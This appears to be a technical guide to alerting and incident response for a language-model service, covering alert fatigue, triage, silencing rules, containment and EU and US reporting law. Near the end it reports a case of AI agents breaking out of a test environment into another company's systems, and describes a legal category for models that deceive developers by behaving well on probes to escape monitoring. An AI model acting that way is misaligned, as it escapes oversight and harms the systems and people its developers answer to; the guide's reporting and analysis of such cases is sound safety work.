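Grouping related alerts reduces the number of messages without changing any threshold. If a filter fault raises refusals in all 50 segments, staff need only one message that lists them. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes a break-in at an American supercomputing centre that set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of which were the same type. Software can group alerts that start at about the same time and share a model version, filter or customer. It should send a new message if a segment joins the group later, since that may be a separate fault.

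### What alert fatigue does to people

*Alert fatigue* means that people respond less well to alerts because they receive too many, or too many useless ones. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. They received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders they received.

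In an observational study of reminders shown to clinicians, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although it should have if clinicians simply got used to them. Repetition seems to reduce acceptance more than familiarity does, but clinicians who receive more reminders may differ in other ways.

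Removing alerts can be harmless. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of surveyed physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. The hospital then removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests the alerts had little effect, but such a study could miss a rare but serious error.

Other hospital studies found similar results, though their designs were weaker. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who reported that fewer than 30% of alarms needed no action, and 35.4 among those who reported more than 70%, but tired nurses may also judge more alarms to be useless. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%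 after an intensive care unit introduced written guidance. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerting, 30 of which found mainly negative effects, including alarms that staff ignored or switched off.

Security teams face far larger numbers of alerts. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts over four years at the supercomputing centre, which had a nine-member security team. Between 24,000 and 134,000 arrived each day. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers. Despite this volume, the alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

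These figures do not apply directly to a language-model service. A doctor decides about a reminder in seconds with a patient waiting, while an engineer may have half an hour for an alert on refusals. The example service would also send a few alerts a day, not thousands. The finding on repeats probably applies best, because an hourly alert about the same unrepaired script is like a repeated reminder about the same patient.

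Operators can measure their own alert fatigue by tracking the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the *uninvestigated rate*. A rise in this rate is a better warning than the share of alerts that staff dismiss because, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, overriding an alert may be the correct decision.

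### Finding out what an alert means

Triage is the quick check that separates a real fault from the causes above. It should start with the cheapest explanations.

Staff first check the data pipeline, the programs that collect and count the logs, to see whether the usual number of replies arrived and whether any arrived twice or without a label. Changing how requests are sent can also create a false jump in refusals. When a customer submits requests to Claude as a batch, Anthropic returns a refused request as a "succeeded" result with a refusal marker. If the operator's program reads that marker only in live traffic, moving a nightly job from batch to live will cause refusals that were already happening to be counted for the first time.

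Staff next check the detector's version and its scores on the frozen items. If neither has changed, they compare segments and releases to see where the rise is concentrated. A rise in one customer's traffic suggests a script or a new use, and a rise confined to one model version suggests a fault in that version.

Repeat users can also distort this comparison. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found refusals in 36.0% of GPT-3.5 conversations and 27.2% of GPT-4 conversations, a difference that was just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049). It was no longer significant once the analysis treated conversations from the same IP address as related (p = 0.079).

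Someone then reads a sample of the replies. If refusals have risen from 40 to 60, a random 30 of them should include about ten of the extra ones, enough to notice a shared topic or phrase. Mixing in unlabeled refusals from a normal hour helps the reader avoid mistaking an old pattern for a new one.

Checking unflagged replies matters most when the refusal count has fallen. Suppose the count drops from 40 to 20 because the detector misses a new wording, and the 20 missed refusals make up about 1% of the unflagged replies. A random sample of 30 unflagged replies would have only a 26% chance of including a missed refusal, while a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. Running a second detector over the unflagged replies and reading the ones it flags is quicker than reading a large random sample.

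Finally, staff record a verdict and the evidence for it.

| Verdict | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the service | A new filter blocks recipes | The filter |
| Harmful change in users | A group tries to extract malware | Perhaps nothing in the alert |
| Harmless change in users | A clinic joins | The segments or standard mix |
| Measurement error | The log counts replies twice | The pipeline or detector |
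| Chance | A single high hour with no pattern | The threshold, if this happens often |
| Unexplained | The rise ends before anyone finds a cause | Review if it recurs |

Without the last category, staff will tend to record every case they can't explain as a false alarm, and the operator will conclude that the alert is worse than it is.

### When staff cannot read the conversations

Triage may stop when staff need to read conversations, because contracts and privacy law can forbid it. In 2025, Anthropic's own privacy controls slowed its engineers' search for faults.

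Machine labels can replace some of the reading. Microsoft's classifiers for the Copilot study were "eyes-off", meaning no researcher saw a conversation. Software removed personal details from the logs, and the classifiers then labeled each conversation with a topic and an intent, such as seeking advice. *It's About Time* (2025), Microsoft AI's public summary of the study, adds that the system extracts only a summary of each conversation and identifies the topic and intent from that.

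Such labels are enough to detect a change in the mix of requests, but usually not to determine whether a refusal was right. For example, "health, seeking advice" fits both a question about the dose on a packet and a request for help with an overdose. A model that reads the full conversation and returns only a verdict would judge refusals better, but the operator needs some text that people are allowed to read to check the model's accuracy.

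To check whether an alert reflects a real fault, staff can read conversations that users submit with complaints or agree to have reviewed, though these users may not be typical. Staff can also write requests on the affected topic and send them to the live service. If refusals about kidney disease have doubled, 50 invented questions about it may reproduce the fault without exposing a patient's conversation. This method may miss faults that depend on long conversations or uploaded files.

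Counts can also reveal private facts. A chart that shows one refusal about HIV in a company with 12 employees may identify the person who asked. The operator should hide counts below a minimum and merge small segments before staff see the data.

### Does silencing an alert hide real incidents?

The best evidence suggests that alerts tend to stay silenced once someone has silenced them. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, such as "ignore this backup program". Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

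Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions go unreviewed because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. Exclusions lasted about as long as others when the rule was the only one covering a particular attack technique, though there were only 71 such cases. The study covers the text of public rules, so it cannot show how many attacks the exclusions hid.

Leaving every alert on is no safer. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the American retailer Target, where the security team did not act on alerts that fired before the attack. Operators need to decide which alerts they can silence, and for how long.

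Dhananjeyan and U recommend first reviewing exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. Of the exclusions based on file locations, 64.1% could be satisfied by an ordinary program with the right filename. In a language-model service, an exclusion for all requests that mention "fiction" is broad and easy to exploit because anyone can use the word, while an exclusion for one verified account is narrow and hard to exploit.

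| Reason for the silence | Scope | Suggested expiry |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's script is looping | That account's repeats of one request | 24 hours |
| Red-team test | The test accounts | End of the test |
| News event | Rises in the affected topic, up to a ceiling | 48 hours |
| Known fault under repair | Repeat messages about the same fault | When the repair goes live |

How long to silence an alert is a matter of judgement, and no study supports 24 hours over 12. Having the silence expire matters more than exactly when it does, because somebody then has to renew it and give a reason. It also helps to set a ceiling above which the alert fires anyway. If a news story doubles refusals on one topic, the alert can stay quiet up to that level and still fire if refusals rise fivefold.

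Alerts on a single seriously harmful output, falling refusals in the probe set, and missing labels should stay on, as should any alert that is the only one covering a segment.

When staff silence an alert, the software should stop sending messages but still log every time the alert would have fired, so that staff can investigate a random sample. If they check 59 silenced alerts and find no real fault, they can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of such alerts were real. They can also add artificial refusals to a copy of the silenced traffic and see whether any other alert detects them.

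Both checks start from the alerts, so neither can find an incident that triggered no alert. Yang and colleagues found their four missed attacks by starting from the security team's incident reports and looking for matching alerts. An operator can do the same with user complaints, press reports and faults that engineers discover by accident. For each one, the operator can record whether an alert fired, whether someone had silenced it, and whether any existing rule could have detected the problem.

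## What should happen when an alert fires?

Staff may need an hour or more to find out what an alert means, and the fault continues to affect users in the meantime. Some decisions therefore have to be made before the cause is known. An operator can settle most of them before any alert fires, starting with whom to call.

### Severity levels

The level of an alert depends on how much harm one bad reply can do, how many people the problem affects and how sure staff are that it is real. The scheme below is a suggestion for the example service. A crisis helpline would rank wrongful refusals much higher.

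| Level | Examples | Whom to call | Start work within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hateful posts on a public account, a reply that encourages suicide, safeguards that have failed completely | On-call engineer, safety lead and a manager who can switch the service off | 5 minutes, day or night |
| 2 | Three confirmed toxic replies in an hour in private chats, half of harmful requests answered, 200 refusals an hour | On-call engineer and a policy reviewer | 30 minutes, day or night |
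| 3 | 60 refusals an hour with no known cause | Engineer on duty | The same working day |
| 4 | A slow rise in one small segment | Nobody; the software files a ticket | The next working day |

Doubt about whether an alert is real should delay drastic action more than it delays calling someone. The detector imagined earlier for the most serious outputs would give the example service about 15 flags a month, 14 of them false. Reading a flagged output takes a minute, so the software should call someone every time and let that person decide whether to shut anything down. For a level 3 alert, staff can wait for a second bad hour.

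The alert level should rise if nobody explains the problem. Twenty extra refusals an hour are a minor problem over one afternoon, but they add up to 1,200 over a 60-hour weekend.

Grok kept replying for more than three hours after xAI's staff had seen bad replies, and outsiders don't know why. An operator can remove one possible cause of such a delay by naming in advance the people who may switch the service off without asking anyone.

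### When refusals rise

Staff should first look for anything that changed shortly before the rise, such as a filter release, an edited prompt, a new model version or a notice from the provider. In the earlier example, a filter fault at 14:10 pushed refusals from 40 to 100 an hour. An engineer who finds a filter release at 14:08 can restore the previous filter before knowing what is wrong with the new one. Switching the filter off would also end the extra refusals, but it could let harmful requests through.

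A deployer cannot roll back its provider's filter, but it can report the fault and send refused requests to a fallback model if it has tested that model. Testing matters because 18 of the 100 refusals an hour are still correct. If the fallback refuses only 60% of harmful requests, it will answer about seven of those 18, and harmful answers will rise from two an hour to nine. Running the probe set through the fallback on an ordinary day would reveal this weakness.

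Sometimes staff should leave the filter alone. When attackers double the harmful requests, refusals rise as much as in a mild filter fault, but the service still answers only four of the 40 harmful requests an hour. If staff mistook this for a fault and loosened the filter until the service refused only half of the harmful requests, it would answer 20 an hour. Restoring yesterday's filter is fairly safe if it worked well, but staff should read a sample of the refused requests before loosening it further.

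### When toxic output bursts

More people may see abuse on a public account while engineers look for the cause, so the first step is to stop public posting, though the operator might not have to stop all of it. If the example service held back only the replies that its first detector flags, staff would have to read about 22 an hour during a tenfold burst, and the number of toxic replies published would fall from two an hour to 0.2. If the detector misses most of the new abuse, the operator has to hold back every reply.

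The rollback comes next and should cover the prompt and the programs around the model as well as the model itself. Grok's underlying model had not changed in July 2025, so an older model with the same faulty instructions might have behaved just as badly.

Removing toxic replies that the model has already published is slow. In a 16-hour fault with 32 toxic replies, the detector would find about 29. Staff can look for the other three by searching for text that resembles the known cases and by reading users' reports. Before deleting a post, they should save a private copy with its time, prompt and scores, which they will need to find the cause. Deleting a post does not remove screenshots of it, so the operator may still have to apologise for it.

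### When the model complies too readily

If the model has begun to answer requests it should refuse, the operator can restore the earlier version or tighten the filter on the affected topic. A model that now writes fraudulent emails but still refuses other harmful requests may need only a stricter fraud filter for a few days. If it answers half of all harmful requests, restoring the earlier version is the better choice.

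Filters do little against sycophancy, because blocking a flattering reply does not give the user an honest one. That leaves changing the prompt or restoring the earlier version.

Neither measure undoes the answers already sent. If the example service answers half of its harmful requests for six hours, it sends 60 harmful answers instead of the usual 12. Staff need to read all 60, because nothing in the log separates the 48 extra ones from the rest, and they should start with cases where someone can still prevent harm. A patient whom the model encouraged to stop taking heart medicine needs a correction that day. An account used to write a fraudulent email may need to be suspended. If privacy rules normally keep staff out of conversations, the operator should settle the terms of emergency access in advance.

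### Comparing the means of containment

| Measure | Speed | Main side effects | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Minutes | May alter unrelated behaviour, or fail to work | Yes, quickly |
| Change a filter's threshold | Minutes | Blocks harmless text, or lets harmful text through | Yes, quickly |
| Retrain a filter | Days or longer | New errors of both kinds | Yes, if the old one still exists |
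| Roll back a version | Minutes for a prompt, up to a day for a large model | Loses improvements and may bring back old faults | Usually |
| Shut down a feature | Minutes | Every user of the feature loses it | Yes, but lost trust may take longer |
| Suspend an account | Minutes | Serious for one person if the decision is wrong | Partly |

The fastest measure is often the least complete, so staff can start with it while they prepare a more complete one. OpenAI, for example, first changed GPT-4o's prompt, then took a day to do the full rollback to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

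An emergency prompt change also gets the least testing. Anthropic tested its instruction to be brief for several weeks and still missed the harm it did, while an emergency edit may get ten minutes of testing. After the edit, staff should run the probe set, including the allowed requests, to check whether the new wording makes the model refuse too much.

Suspending accounts helps only if a few people cause the problem. It would suit the earlier case of one person who sent 60 harmful requests in an hour, but it would not fix a faulty filter.

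### How one repair causes the next alert

A filter that blocks more abuse usually blocks more harmless text as well. Suppose that during a tenfold burst of toxic output, the operator lets the first detector block replies instead of only flagging them. Each hour, it blocks 1.8 of the two toxic replies and about 20 harmless ones. Each block counts as a refusal, so refusals rise from 40 to about 60 an hour, and a refusal alert set at 59 will fire in more than half of the following hours.

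A stricter filter setting may be acceptable during the burst, when it blocks about 11 harmless replies for every toxic one. Once engineers have repaired the prompt, it blocks more than 100 for every toxic one. The stricter setting should therefore expire automatically, and staff should raise the refusal limit while it lasts. If they expect 60 refusals an hour, for example, a limit three standard deviations above the average would be 83.

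Tightening a filter can increase refusals, and automatic rules can turn this side effect into a loop. For example, one rule might tighten the filter after three toxic replies in an hour, while another loosens it at 59 refusals. After the first rule tightens the filter, refusals rise until the second rule loosens it, and the toxic replies return. Both rules work as designed, but neither fixes the bad prompt that caused the toxic replies.

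Suspensions can go wrong in a similar way. A rule that suspends any account after five refusals in an hour may be reasonable on a normal day, but during a filter fault it would suspend customers who had only pressed "try again".

To prevent such loops, the operator can let only one automatic rule control each setting and require a person's approval before the rule acts a second time. A refusal alert should be able to call staff but not weaken a filter that another alert has just strengthened. Automatic suspensions should pause while a refusal alert is open.

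### Which actions may run without a person?

Automatic action makes most sense when harm builds up quickly and the remedy is easy to undo.

| Software may do this alone | A person should decide |
|---|---|
| Hold flagged public posts for review | Delete published posts |
| Stop a new release from reaching more users | Switch off the whole service |
| Restore the previous filter soon after a release | Loosen a safety filter |
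| Send refused requests to a tested fallback | Close an account permanently |

Even the actions on the left have drawbacks. The operator can multiply the chance that the alert is real by the harm that quick action would prevent, and compare the result with the chance that the alert is false multiplied by the harm that needless action would cause.

Suppose the example service releases a new filter, and the next hour brings at least 59 refusals. Past records show that about one release in 50 raises refusals to 60 an hour. A fault of that size triggers the alert in 57% of hours, while a sound release triggers it by chance in 0.26%. The chance that the alert is real is therefore

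(0.02 × 0.57) / (0.02 × 0.57 + 0.98 × 0.0026) ≈ 0.82

As in the earlier cost example, the fault costs $200 an hour and a needless rollback costs $2,000. The alert fires at three in the morning, and nobody will look at it for six hours. If the fault is real, an immediate rollback avoids $1,200 of harm.

- **Expected harm avoided:** 0.82 × $1,200 = $984
- **Expected cost of a needless rollback:** 0.18 × $2,000 = $360

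The software should roll back. But if the alert fired at three in the afternoon, an engineer could check it within half an hour, so rolling back would avoid only $100 of harm, or $82 after allowing for the chance of a false alarm. Waiting for the engineer would then be better. The two options are equally good when the engineer would take about two and a quarter hours to check.

The answer also changes if there has been no recent release. If faults occur once a month, an hour with 59 refusals has only about a 23% chance of reflecting a real fault. The expected benefit of a rollback at night falls to $276, and the expected cost rises to $1,540. At 65 refusals the chance is about 73%, and the expected benefit again exceeds the expected cost, as long as there is a change to undo that could plausibly have caused the fault.

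These figures depend heavily on the one-in-50 estimate, which a new service will not have. If only one release in 500 were faulty, the chance that the alert was real would fall to about 30%, and the software should wait. An operator with few past releases should probably start by having a person decide on every rollback, and record what each alert turned out to be.

### When to close an incident

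One hour with fewer refusals is weak evidence that a repair worked. If refusals are still averaging 60 an hour, the count will fall below 59 in 43% of hours. Three hours are much more informative, because the expected total is 120 if the repair worked and 180 if it failed. If it failed, the total would be below 150 only about 1% of the time.

Toxic output takes longer to judge. If toxic replies were still arriving at two an hour, 90 minutes without one would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so an afternoon without any is good evidence that the burst has ended. But a partial repair might leave 0.5 an hour, which would produce about 36 toxic replies over three days, compared with 14 at the normal rate. Staff can lower the severity level after the first afternoon without toxic replies and keep the incident open for the three days to check for a partial repair.

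A normal count is only one of the conditions for closing an incident. Staff should also be able to tick off the following:

- They have reproduced the fault on a test copy, or have recorded the cause as unexplained and set a date to look again.
- Every emergency setting has either gone or has an owner and an expiry date.
- They have read the affected replies and contacted anyone at risk.
- The probe set now includes requests that would have revealed the fault.
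- Someone has decided whether the law requires a report.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* for the most capable models, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets a similar standard. It treats a serious incident as resolved when the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A provider that had only restored the normal refusal rate would not meet this standard.

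### Which laws require a report?

Under the reporting laws in force in Europe and the United States, the duty to report depends on what the output led to and who made the model, not on a set refusal rate or toxicity rate.

The EU's AI Act uses the term *serious incident*. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, this is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

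- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the most advanced models, have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The statutory deadline, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is only "without undue delay". The Commission's code sets exact limits, counted from the day providers learn that their model was involved: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or an infringement of fundamental rights. Providers then send an update at least every four weeks and a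 final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The chairs who led the drafting of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules.

Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a separate duty to report serious incidents under *Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act. They have 15 days to report, or ten if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. They may send an incomplete report first. The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that leaves an alert unread for several days could leave the provider less time to report.

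The high-risk duty probably doesn't apply to anyone yet. According to the European Union's *Article 113*, the general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed those rules, also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that providers of high-risk systems will need. A company that makes both the model and the high-risk system will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

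California's SB 53 requires *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a *critical safety incident* to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours instead of 15 days, counted from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Under the New York law, the largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

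| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, under the code | Applies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | 2 to 15 days | Probably dormant until December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Applies |
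| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The example service would have no duty under any of these rules if it only rented a model for customer support. It should still tell the provider about a serious fault, because the provider may have to report it.

### Would a refusal spike or a toxic burst qualify?

A refusal spike could count as an incident in Europe but would rarely be a serious one. The Commission's draft guidance lists large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction, according to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. The European Commission (2025) wrote that draft only for high-risk systems, so it only hints at how general-purpose models would be treated. Wrongly refusing recipe requests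 for an afternoon, for example, would not harm anyone's health. But if a faulty filter made a model refuse someone who asked for help after an overdose, and that person died, the provider would have ten days to report it under the code, as long as a causal link was reasonably likely.

A toxic burst is harder to classify. A few dozen private insults would probably not qualify as a serious incident. Hateful posts to a large public audience might infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination, and the provider would then have 15 days to report it. The code lists hateful content as an example of a risk for providers to consider, but this does not make every hateful reply a serious incident. The reporting duty did not cover Grok's antisemitic posts, which appeared less than four weeks before it began.

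Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's amended AI Act has banned companies from offering a system without reasonable safeguards if it foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The safeguards must prevent misuse and correct any that people have observed or reported. A provider would find it easier to show that it meets this standard if it had an over-compliance alert on image requests and a record of what staff did when the alert fired. The ban covers images of intimate parts and sexually explicit acts, so some edits that only make clothing more revealing may fall outside it.

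The American laws set a much higher bar for mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. One covers harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The other two require a death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model.

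The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that behaved well on probes to hide dangerous behaviour from its developer might qualify, but an ordinary rise in harmful answers would not.

| Event | EU AI Act | California and New York |
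|---|---|---|
| Refusals double for an afternoon | No | No |
| The model refuses a person in crisis, who then dies | Possibly, within 10 days | Almost certainly not |
| A few dozen users receive private insults | Probably not | No |
| The model posts hate to a large public audience | Possibly, within 15 days | No |
| The model gives weapon instructions that nobody uses | Probably not | No |

The table assumes that the law covers the company. The last row describes a *near miss*, a case in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under the code, providers include patterns of near misses in a report on a connected serious incident, but the reporting deadlines do not apply to a near miss alone.

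The American laws may not cover even a much more serious event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether state law required a report, because nobody was hurt and deception is hard to prove. They argue that developers should have to report unexpected behaviour and failures of safeguards before anyone is harmed. Under such a rule, developers might well have to report a sudden, steep drop in how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

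European law seems to reach further. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Uuk reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A company may therefore have to explain an incident to a regulator even if it had no clear duty to report it.

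### Keeping evidence

Alert records can supply much of what an incident report needs. Under the code, providers give the start and end dates of the incident, or their best estimates, and describe the chain of events, the harm, the response and the cause, including their analysis of it. A CUSUM chart helps estimate the start, and a log of changes helps explain it. According to the code's recitals, such information may be lost or overwritten before a provider learns of a serious incident. Under the code, providers keep their records for at least five years.

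Under the European Union's rules, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities about an incident before investigating it in any way that alters the system and could affect later study of the causes. Removing lines from the live prompt to see which one matters looks much more like an investigation than rolling back to an old version to protect users, which is arguably a corrective measure. In either case, it is safer to save the faulty prompt, filter, settings and logs first, and then experiment on a copy.

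Standards for describing AI incidents are more developed than standards for deciding when one has begun. The European Commission is trying to align its report form for high-risk systems with the OECD's common reporting framework, but participants at the NIST workshops were still asking for thresholds that would trigger a review. An operator that files minor incidents under the same headings as a legal report will find a serious one easier to write up.

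### Telling users

Users need to know about a fault if it may have harmed them or if they can do something about it. For a refusal fault, a short notice on a status page is usually enough: "Between 14:10 and 15:00 today, our assistant wrongly refused some questions about medicines. We have fixed the fault, so please ask again." Someone who received dangerous advice should get a direct message with the correct information, because they may never look at a status page.

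Business customers also need the exact times, the affected model or filter and any lasting change in behaviour, so they can mark the event on their own charts and decide whether to reset a baseline. The notice can leave out details that would help someone repeat an attack.

Providers should also announce planned changes, so that a deployer whose refusals jump an hour after a notice knows to check the update first. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.
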